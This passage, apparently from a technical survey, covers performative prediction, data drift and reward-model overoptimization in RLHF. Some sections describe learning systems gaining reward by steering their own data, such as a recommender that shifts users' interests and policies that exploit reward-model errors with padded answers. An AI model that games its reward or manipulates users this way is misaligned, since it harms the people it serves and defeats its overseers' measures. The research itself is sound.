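- e, the sensitivity, limits how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in θ. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data change.
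- μ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most eβ/μ, so retraining converges if this factor is below 1. In the house-price example, squared error has β = μ = 2, so the condition is e < 1. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. The training losses of large neural networks generally aren't convex in their parameters, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that retraining a reward model will converge.

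An abrupt response to a model's predictions can mean that no stable model exists. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road whenever its traffic forecast is below ½ and avoid it otherwise, so that traffic is either 1 or 0. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is ½, which is always off by ½.

### Stable models and optimal models

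A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after being deployed itself. In symbols, the stable model θ_S minimises the loss on a fixed D(θ_S), while the optimal model θ_O minimises PR(θ), the loss of each θ on its own D(θ). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property implies the other in general.

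In the house-price example the two coincide, because the estimate affects the mean price but not how much prices vary. They separate when a prediction can make outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin with a visible mark X, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + bX + eθX. Under squared error,

θ_S = b / (1 − e) and θ_O = b / (1 − 2e)

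When b and e are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75% for a coin marked 1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, for an average loss of 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time, for an average loss of 0.1833. Its forecasts are overconfident, but they push the coin further from an even chance, which makes it more predictable and lowers the loss by more than the overconfidence raises it.

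Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts that explain the difference. If φ is the current model, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is called learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data. Steering means reducing this second quantity. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one raises the loss on current data from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but steering then lowers the loss by 0.0111. Retraining would keep the stable model because it compares models only on current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point contain no evidence that a better model exists.

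Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback strength, e, is small. If the loss is μ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the distance between them is at most 2Le/μ. But "optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest prediction error, and a bank could reduce its error by charging certain customers rates that make them almost sure to default.

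### Feedback mixed with exogenous drift

Most deployed models face both causes of change at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − a_t) · D(θ) + a_t · P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, and a_t is its share of the data at time t. Suppose half of all house sellers ignore the published estimate and sell at a mean price of 1, while the other half respond with e = 1.2. The overall mean is

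0.5 × (1 + 1.2θ) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + 0.6θ

Retraining from 0 now gives 1, 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and approaches 2.5. The contraction factor is (1 − a)eβ/μ = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so each retraining removes 40% of the remaining distance to 2.5. The same feedback made retraining diverge when it affected all the data, but retraining converges when the feedback affects only half the data and P_t is constant.

The result is still a bad estimate. When the estimate is 2.5, the sellers who follow it get 4 on average and the others get 1, so it differs from each group's average by 1.5. That adds 2.25 to the squared error, on top of the variation within each group. An estimate of 0.77 would add only 0.69, but retraining would move the estimate away from that value.

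Exogenous drift then moves the stable point. If the mean price among sellers who ignore the estimate rises by 0.1 between retrainings, the stable estimate rises by 0.125 each time, and the retrained model stays about 0.31 behind the stable estimate. Without feedback, the lag would be 0.05.

Lee and Zrnic prove a limit on the total cost of such lags. They define stability regret as the sum of the extra performative risk in each round, compared with deploying that round's stable model. Let a_min be the smallest exogenous share in any round. Their theorem assumes that D(θ) has sensitivity e, that the loss has smoothness β and strong convexity μ, and that performative risk changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ. If

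c = (1 − a_min) · eβ/μ < 1

then the regret of repeated retraining is at most

L/(1 − c) · ( initial distance to the stable point + total distance the stable point moves )

If both P_t and its share are constant, the stable point never moves, and total regret stays bounded however long the system runs. If P_t jumps repeatedly, the bound grows with each jump. The condition on c must hold even in the worst round, so with e = 1.2, a single round without exogenous data would raise c to 1.2 and the theorem would no longer apply.

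Exogenous change therefore makes the target harder to track, while feedback makes it harder to optimise. A search for the optimal model is reliable when performative risk is convex, with a single valley, but feedback can create several valleys even if the loss is convex. Under an additional technical condition, Lee and Zrnic guarantee a curvature of at least μ − 2(1 − a)eβ. For the mixed house-price example this is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the guarantee fails even though retraining converges. (The risk in this simple example is convex anyway.)

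When the risk is convex, a developer can approach the optimum by deploying two slightly different models to two halves of the population and moving towards the one with the lower loss. The regret bound for this method grows with the number of parameters, which makes it uninformative for a large neural network.

An experiment tested the retraining results on credit records from 30,000 people, with a simulated population that adjusted some of its features to get better scores. Regret was lower if the exogenous part's share shrank quickly when that part changed at random every round, and if its share stayed large when that part was fixed. Both results match the theory, but the researchers chose how people responded, so the experiment can't show how strong the feedback is in real lending.

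### Telling the two causes apart

A detector such as ADWIN can find either kind of change but can't identify its cause, and more historical data may not help. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show why when predictions affect outcomes but not inputs. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same input, no two people in the record have identical inputs and different predictions, so the effect of the prediction is confounded with the effect of the inputs.

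Suppose a lender scores applicants by θx, where x is their debt. Each unit of debt raises the risk of default by b, and each unit of the score raises it by c through higher interest rates. Past loans show only the total effect per unit of debt, b + cθ. If θ = 1 and the total is 0.6, the score may have no effect (b = 0.6, c = 0) or a large one (b = 0.1, c = 0.5). Both explanations fit every past loan, but if the lender halves θ, the total effect stays at 0.6 under the first and falls to 0.35 under the second.

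Comparing data from before and after the lender changes its model also wouldn't show whether the change caused any difference, because b may have drifted in the meantime. A recession in the same month could produce the same data.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three conditions that can make the effect identifiable, provided that the lender stores its predictions:

- The predictions include some randomness, so that similar applicants get different scores.
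- The predictions take only a few values, such as "approve" and "refuse". Applicants just above and below a cut-off are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off reflects the decision.
- The model is much more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the direct relation can't imitate the pattern of its predictions.

Randomness is the most dependable of the three conditions because the lender controls it, while the third depends on an assumption about how simple the world is.

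*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, which detects drift caused by a model's own predictions by deliberately varying them. It divides the range of one input into bands and predicts 1 in some bands and 0 in the others, regardless of the true labels. After each trial, which lasts a fixed number of examples (1,000 by default), it swaps the predictions. If correct predictions attract more examples of the same kind, those examples should become more common during each trial and stop increasing after the swap, a pattern that exogenous drift would not be expected to follow.

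For each class, CheckerBoard compares the first 100 and last 100 examples of every trial. It records how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted examples changed, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

No public data set had known performative drift, so the researchers wrote a generator. It draws examples from many small clusters and raises or lowers a cluster's weight by σ whenever the prediction for one of its examples matches a target. Each setting had 50 runs of 100,000 examples. The table shows how often CheckerBoard reported performative drift in two of the experiments.

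| Feedback strength σ | Matches make similar examples rarer | Matches make similar examples more common, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Strong feedback is easy to detect, while the test can't distinguish the weakest feedback from none. The paper describes false-alarm rates between 0% and 20% as low, but the test uses a 1% significance level, so a rate of 10% is ten times what a well-calibrated test should produce.

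CheckerBoard mostly did not flag sudden exogenous changes as feedback unless they came more often than the swaps. It can still report feedback wrongly if exogenous drift moves a cluster from one band to another during a trial. It was also tested on three real data sets with artificial feedback added. Detection was nearly perfect on water quality and loan records, except at the weakest setting, but failed completely on card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent.

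An ordinary drift detector that monitors error can miss drift caused by the model's own feedback. In a comparison using a simple classifier that caused performative drift, ADWIN detected the drift at all but the weakest setting. DDM never detected it, because the self-fulfilling feedback lowered the classifier's error rate and DDM responds only to increases.

CheckerBoard's main drawback is that it replaces useful predictions with arbitrary ones. When that same classifier handled a quarter of the examples, detection at one setting fell from 100% to 58%, and when it handled half, detection fell to 4%. The classifier soon pushed the stream into a steady state, leaving no further drift to detect. A lender would therefore have to use CheckerBoard for most of its decisions for a while, which few lenders or regulators would accept. Randomising a small share of decisions replaces fewer useful predictions,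 but it measures how a decision affects the person concerned, not how it changes who applies next.

### Training methods that exploit feedback

Feedback also gives a learning system a second way to improve its score. A news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can predict better, or it can change its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive for such a change hidden if the training method wouldn't lead a learner to act on it, and revealed if it would. They add that training on human feedback can create the same incentive, since a system could do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

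They built two small tests in which a learner should ignore the future. In the first, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and can reduce the error at the next step by more.

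The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by half a point, but an agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The agents are trained to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

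Ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It often failed when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Learners that had improved their own future data scored better when compared, so their parameters spread. Selection among learners therefore restored the incentive to influence future data, even though each learner trained only on its immediate reward.

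A longer time horizon doesn't explain every failure. Population-based training failed even when it selected learners after every step, perhaps because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so is in a better position. The researchers tested this explanation with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, using no selection among learners and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs with a special starting point, it learned to cooperate most of the time, but it always learned to defect without that starting point.

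In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, so the results are evidence about how training methods respond to feedback, not about how much real recommenders change their users.

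The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it causes. This nearly eliminated the failures in the two tests, except in some cases with small populations. It didn't reduce the shift in the news simulation, where the copies soon had different users.

Later theory of performative prediction helps explain these results. Ordinary retraining compares models on data that already exist, so it can't favour a model for its effect on future data. Population-based training compares learners on data they have already influenced, so it can reward a learner for making its data easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Lee and Zrnic's search for the optimal model rewards steering by design, because it compares models by their loss after deployment. A developer who replaces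 retraining with such a search can change how a system affects people without changing its loss function.

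## How exogenous drift affects a reward model

A reward model can go out of date because of changes that neither it nor the policy caused. Tastes shift, companies rewrite their instructions to labelers, and answers that were true become false. As before, X is a prompt with two responses and Y is the labeler's choice.

### Types of shift in preference data

Covariate shift occurs when people start asking about new topics or in new languages. Suppose a company trained its reward model on comparisons of English answers and then launches its assistant in Vietnam. What Vietnamese speakers like in an answer hasn't changed, but the reward model has seen hardly any Vietnamese text and may score it badly. (A policy in training also sends its reward model new kinds of response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this as covariate shift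 too, but its cause is the training process.)

New users can cause covariate shift, real drift or both. If they ask different questions but judge answers as earlier users did, only P(X) changes. If they prefer different answers to the same questions, P(Y|X) changes, because X usually doesn't record who is judging. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) warns that a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons can be systematically misaligned with such users. It develops distributionally robust training, which optimizes the policy in advance for the worst case among distributions close to the training data.

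Prior shift has almost no meaning for pairwise comparisons. Suppose response a beats response b with probability q, and a coin toss decides which of them the labeler sees first. The probability that the first response wins is

½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is, so a change in preferences can't move it. If the first response wins much more than half the time, labelers are probably favouring a position on the screen.

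Prior shift matters for a scorer that learns from single labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose 10% of an assistant's responses are unsafe, and the share rises to 30% because more people try the usual tricks for getting around its safeguards. If safe and unsafe responses each look the same as before, every response's odds of being unsafe are now 3.9 times as high. A response that had a 25% chance of being unsafe now has a 56% chance. The scorer still ranks responses correctly, but a fixed cut-off for blocking them is now too lenient.

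Real drift changes which of two responses people should or do prefer. In December 2022, a labeler comparing two answers to the question of how many countries use the euro should have chosen "19" over "20". Croatia adopted the euro the following month, which reversed the right choice although the prompt and answers stayed the same. New instructions can reverse many comparisons at once, for instance if a company starts telling labelers to prefer short answers. The company knows when it changed its instructions, but nobody tells it when people's tastes change.

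### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt preference training to real drift. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities imply a reward for response a to prompt x:

r(x, a) = β · log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] + a term that depends only on x

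Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The last term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so DPO fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the policy.

Their version, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, lets the reward depend on time:

P(a beats b at time t) = sigmoid( r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t) )

The aim is to learn the reward at the present time, T. If a beat b at an earlier time t, that comparison adds the following to the loss:

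−γ^(T−t−1) · log sigmoid( r(x, a, T) − r(x, b, T) )

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and works like the forgetting factor for data streams. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older has a weight of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and one 60 steps older has a weight of about 0.05. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues don't assume that preferences move in any particular way. They only limit the total distance moved. If θ_t stands for the parameters of the best policy at time t, the assumption is

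Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B

The budget B limits the total distance that preferences move, so one large jump can use up as much of it as many small steps. For a simple class of policies with d parameters, setting γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) gives a proven bound on the expected loss of reward compared with the best current policy. The loss is at most of order d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. For a fixed B, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for unchanging rewards have a bound of order n^(−1/2), which takes only four times as much data to halve. The formula for γ also requires B, which a developer is unlikely to know.

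In practice, γ may not need careful tuning. In a small synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. The path length is about 3.1, for which the formula gives γ = 0.94. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of held-out preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window could match NS-DPO, but its results depended more on the window length than NS-DPO's did on γ.

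Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of preference data. They simulated all of the drift:

- In a survey of global opinion, they gradually replaced American answers with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Writing the date into the prompt hardly helped.
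- In UltraFeedback, a set of prompts and responses, one reward model supplied the labels before a change point and another supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO's lead over methods that ignore time grew as the change came later and affected more pairs.
- In a set of conversations about harmful requests, the labels switched from a helpfulness scorer to a safety scorer. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO was more than 10 points ahead of DPO.

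The relative weight of old and new labels explains much of the UltraFeedback result. If the change comes at step 81 of 100 and reverses every label, 80% of the training labels are wrong by the new standard, so DPO learns the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry 65% of the total weight, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

Such a large reversal is an extreme case. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when nothing changed, and also when the change affected no more than 70% of the UltraFeedback pairs. For the conversations with a sudden switch, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know if the change were unannounced. The experiments are good evidence that discounting works when recent labels contradict most of the old ones, but they don't show that real preferences change that much.

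Discounting also assumes that the latest choices are the ones to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that this is appropriate when people have genuinely changed their minds but not when their choices changed because they were tired, and that choices alone seldom show which has happened. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* instead has a reward model adapt to unfamiliar preferences from examples in its input. The model uses how long people take to choose as well as what they choose, and the paper proves that these response times can make the reward identifiable. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and records of human decisions.

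### Do people's judgments change?

People can revise their standards within an hour. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted lists if most entries were. The paper calls this criteria drift. The recorded grades can understate it, since one participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found something similar and asks whether it is a real change in standards or a reaction to the particular outputs people saw.

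Asking people the same question twice gives less information than it seems to. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. But suppose a person's preferences never change and they choose their favourite with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, their two choices agree with probability

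p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Ordinary noise could therefore explain the whole result.

*Moral Change or Noise?* has better evidence of drift. It asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. In three of four tests on the 153 least consistent people, models trained on one session made more errors the longer they were in use, whereas constant noise would have kept the error rate level. Other participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions, perhaps because they had settled their views or were tired.

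Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content gave no basis for a stable preference. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common it is.

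Studies of other text labels are also suggestive, but their results have other possible explanations. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.98, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while κ was 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the annotators were under pressure from academic work when they labelled the batches with long gaps. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, and each annotator's new scores agreed better with the other's new scores than with their own old ones. They may have converged on a new standard, but the texts included some on which they had first differed by more than 50 points, and such large differences tend to shrink on rescoring anyway.

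The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters choose the better answer or say that the two are tied or both bad. The study analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. This share rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years.

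Voters became harsher, but in 2024 they didn't change which model they preferred. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of zero, with a margin of error of about two points over the 7.4 months of data. If people's standards rise by the same amount for every response, R(a) − R(b) and the Bradley-Terry probability stay the same, so there is no drift for a pairwise reward model. But the same rise is real drift for a scorer trained on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels, which would become too lenient.

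The votes are weaker evidence about fixed responses than about fixed models, because voters wrote new prompts and saw new answers each time, and the data don't include the text. The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, so harder questions probably don't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to higher expectations as models improved. But average model quality on the site rose almost steadily over time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

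None of these studies measures how fast preferences between the same two responses change over months or years. Such changes would be hard to measure with existing training data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference data sets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, and lack the repeated items or dates this requires.

### Why detectors struggle with preference labels

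Drift detectors work best with frequent, reliable labels, and preference data usually provide neither. Suppose a reward model agrees with labelers on 72% of comparisons, roughly the figure for InstructGPT, and drift then reverses the preferred response in 5% of pairs. On those pairs, agreement falls from 72% to 28%, so overall agreement falls by only 2.2 points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 2,600 new comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the model had agreed with labelers 98% of the time before the same drift, the test would need about 85. Tests without labels can't detect this kind of change.

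A change in who does the labelling can also look like a change in preference. Suppose 70% of engineers but only 30% of teachers prefer a short answer to a longer one. If 80% of the labelers are engineers, the short answer wins with probability

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If the company hires more teachers and the share of engineers falls to 40%, the probability becomes 0.46 and the majority preference flips, although nobody has changed their mind. The probability would also fall to 0.46 with the original labelers if support for the short answer dropped by 16 points in both groups. Anonymous comparisons of these two answers can't distinguish the two explanations, and more comparisons wouldn't necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the hidden types of labeler behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of at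 least three responses.

Recording who gave each label lets a developer check whether the same person's judgments change over time. Chen and colleagues tracked voters using identifiers based on network addresses. When the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, "both are bad" votes rose by 2.3 points a month, so a changing pool of voters can't explain the whole trend. Newcomers' first votes also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. A company that replaces all its labelers at once can't make the first comparison, and in the second it couldn't separate new standards from differences between the people.

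Automated judges can drift too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly for a month. Switching to another chatbot generally changed a score more than waiting a month did. The main exception was Mistral, whose scores moved mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. If a company uses a chatbot to label preferences, the chatbot's judgments may therefore change even though the company hasn't switched chatbots.

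A more reliable check is to have the same people judge a fixed set of response pairs again at intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time. Repeating some pairs within a session shows how much of the change is noise, and the direction of the changes also helps distinguish drift from noise. Suppose labelers reverse 60 of 300 earlier choices between a long and a short answer. If the original choices were evenly split, noise should produce about as many reversals in each direction. If 42 of the 60 favour the short answer, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce at least that many less than 0.2% of the time. Labelers may remember their earlier choices, so the kidney study shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time.

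## Why shift caused by optimization differs from drift in the world

When labelers judge the same pairs again, the responses are fixed, so any systematic change must come from the labelers. Policy training changes the responses themselves, even if people's preferences stay the same. This covariate shift differs from the usual kind because the reward model's own scores determine how P(X) changes.

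### How selection raises the error

Let R be a response's true reward, R′ the reward model's score for it, and e = R′ − R the model's error. Policy training tries to maximise the average score minus b times the KL divergence from the old policy π₀, where b is the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R′(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because, for any policy π, the objective equals

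b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*)

and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π is π*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this reweighting exponential tilting and treat it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Actual training only approximates it.

Each response's importance weight is therefore w = exp(R′/b)/Z. The average error under the new policy is

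E_new[e] = E_old[w · e] = E_old[e] + Cov_old(w, e)

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the weights average 1. The mean error therefore rises by the covariance, under the old policy, between a response's error and its weight.

The same identity holds for exogenous covariate shift, but the weights then have a different source. When a company launches its assistant in Vietnam, the weights depend on who starts using it, not on the reward model's errors. The model may overrate or underrate Vietnamese answers, so there is no general reason to expect a positive covariance.

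Selection on R′ gives a reason for a response's weight to covary with its error, because R′ includes the error. Overrating a response raises its score and therefore its weight. When R and e are independent under the old policy, the average weight of responses with error e is proportional to exp(e/b), which increases with e, so the covariance can't be negative.

Without independence, there are exceptions. A model that understates every difference in reward, such as R′ = R/2, has errors that fall as the score rises, so selection lowers the mean error. If the score always equals the average true reward of the responses that receive it, the covariance between error and score is zero. But a developer can check this only for scores that the old policy's responses often receive, and strong selection favours scores they rarely receive.

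Suppose that R and e are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero under the old policy, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Exponential tilting moves a bell curve by its variance divided by b and leaves its width the same. With b = 0.5, the three averages rise as follows:

- true reward by 1/0.5 = 2
- error by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5
- score by 1.25/0.5 = 2.5

True reward improves, but the score overstates the improvement by a quarter. Weakening the penalty raises both true reward and error further, with true reward always rising four times as much as error. Ordinary noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but it can't explain overoptimization, in which true reward stalls or falls.

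### Why true reward can fall

One possible explanation is heavy-tailed error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that under the old policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. If a new policy produces such errors once in a thousand responses, the mean error rises by about 15, but the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is only 0.02. With the bell-curve error of the previous example, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 450.

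Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If scores are heavy-tailed under the old policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. These policies may have no higher true reward than the old policy, so a KL penalty can't rule out this failure. If R and e are independent and light-tailed, and R has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

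Kwa and colleagues find the same result without using KL divergence, for an optimizer that accepts only responses whose scores exceed a rising threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward ends up back at its original level, because nearly all the highest scores come from extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise shows that score and true reward can be negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's.

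If a reward model's error is independent of true reward, favouring responses with higher scores can't lower average true reward below the old policy's, even if the error is heavy-tailed. Any rule that favours higher scores gives better responses more weight on average, so the covariance between true reward and weight is at least zero. If the new policy is worse than the old one, the errors must therefore depend on true reward.

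This can happen if the errors are concentrated in unusual responses. Suppose the old policy writes three kinds of answer:

- 89.9% are ordinary, with a score and a true reward of 0.
- 10% are good, with a score and a true reward of 2.
- 0.1% are very long and padded, with a score of 4 and a true reward of −4.

The next table shows the best policy for several values of b.

| Penalty b | Good answers | Padded answers | Average score | Average true reward |
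|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 44% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 32% | 2.45 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% | 3.93 | −3.80 |

At first, true reward rises because good answers become more common. It then falls as padded answers replace them, while the reward model's score keeps rising. No error is larger than 8, so the error distribution isn't heavy-tailed. On the old policy's answers, the reward model looks almost perfect, with a mean error of 0.008. A test on 1,000 of those answers would typically include only one padded answer.

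Selecting for high scores can also fail when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, but has a variance of 4 for middling ones, whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses. As selection gets stronger, average true reward approaches 1, the top of the middling range, and not 0 as the paper states. Stronger selection therefore still never leads to excellent responses.

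*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that dependence between true reward and error isn't enough on its own to make true reward decline under selection. If the two are jointly normal and true reward has the larger variance, true reward keeps rising, whatever their covariance. The paper also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors occur with the smallest true rewards. For one choice of parameters, average true reward is 1 overall but only about 0.0025 among options that score above 20.

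Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with a very high score. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests these models have light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the declines seen in experiments probably come from dependence between error and true reward.

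### Measuring the decline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported such a decline in labelers' judgments, but labels were too expensive to map it in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the labelers with a model. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT served as the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

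They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the old policy's gold reward to zero. The following curves fitted the gold reward:

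best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and both can differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

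Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold reward declined more slowly when policies were optimized against them. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

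Gao and colleagues also derive the split from the bell-curve example. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward's share of any rise in the score is

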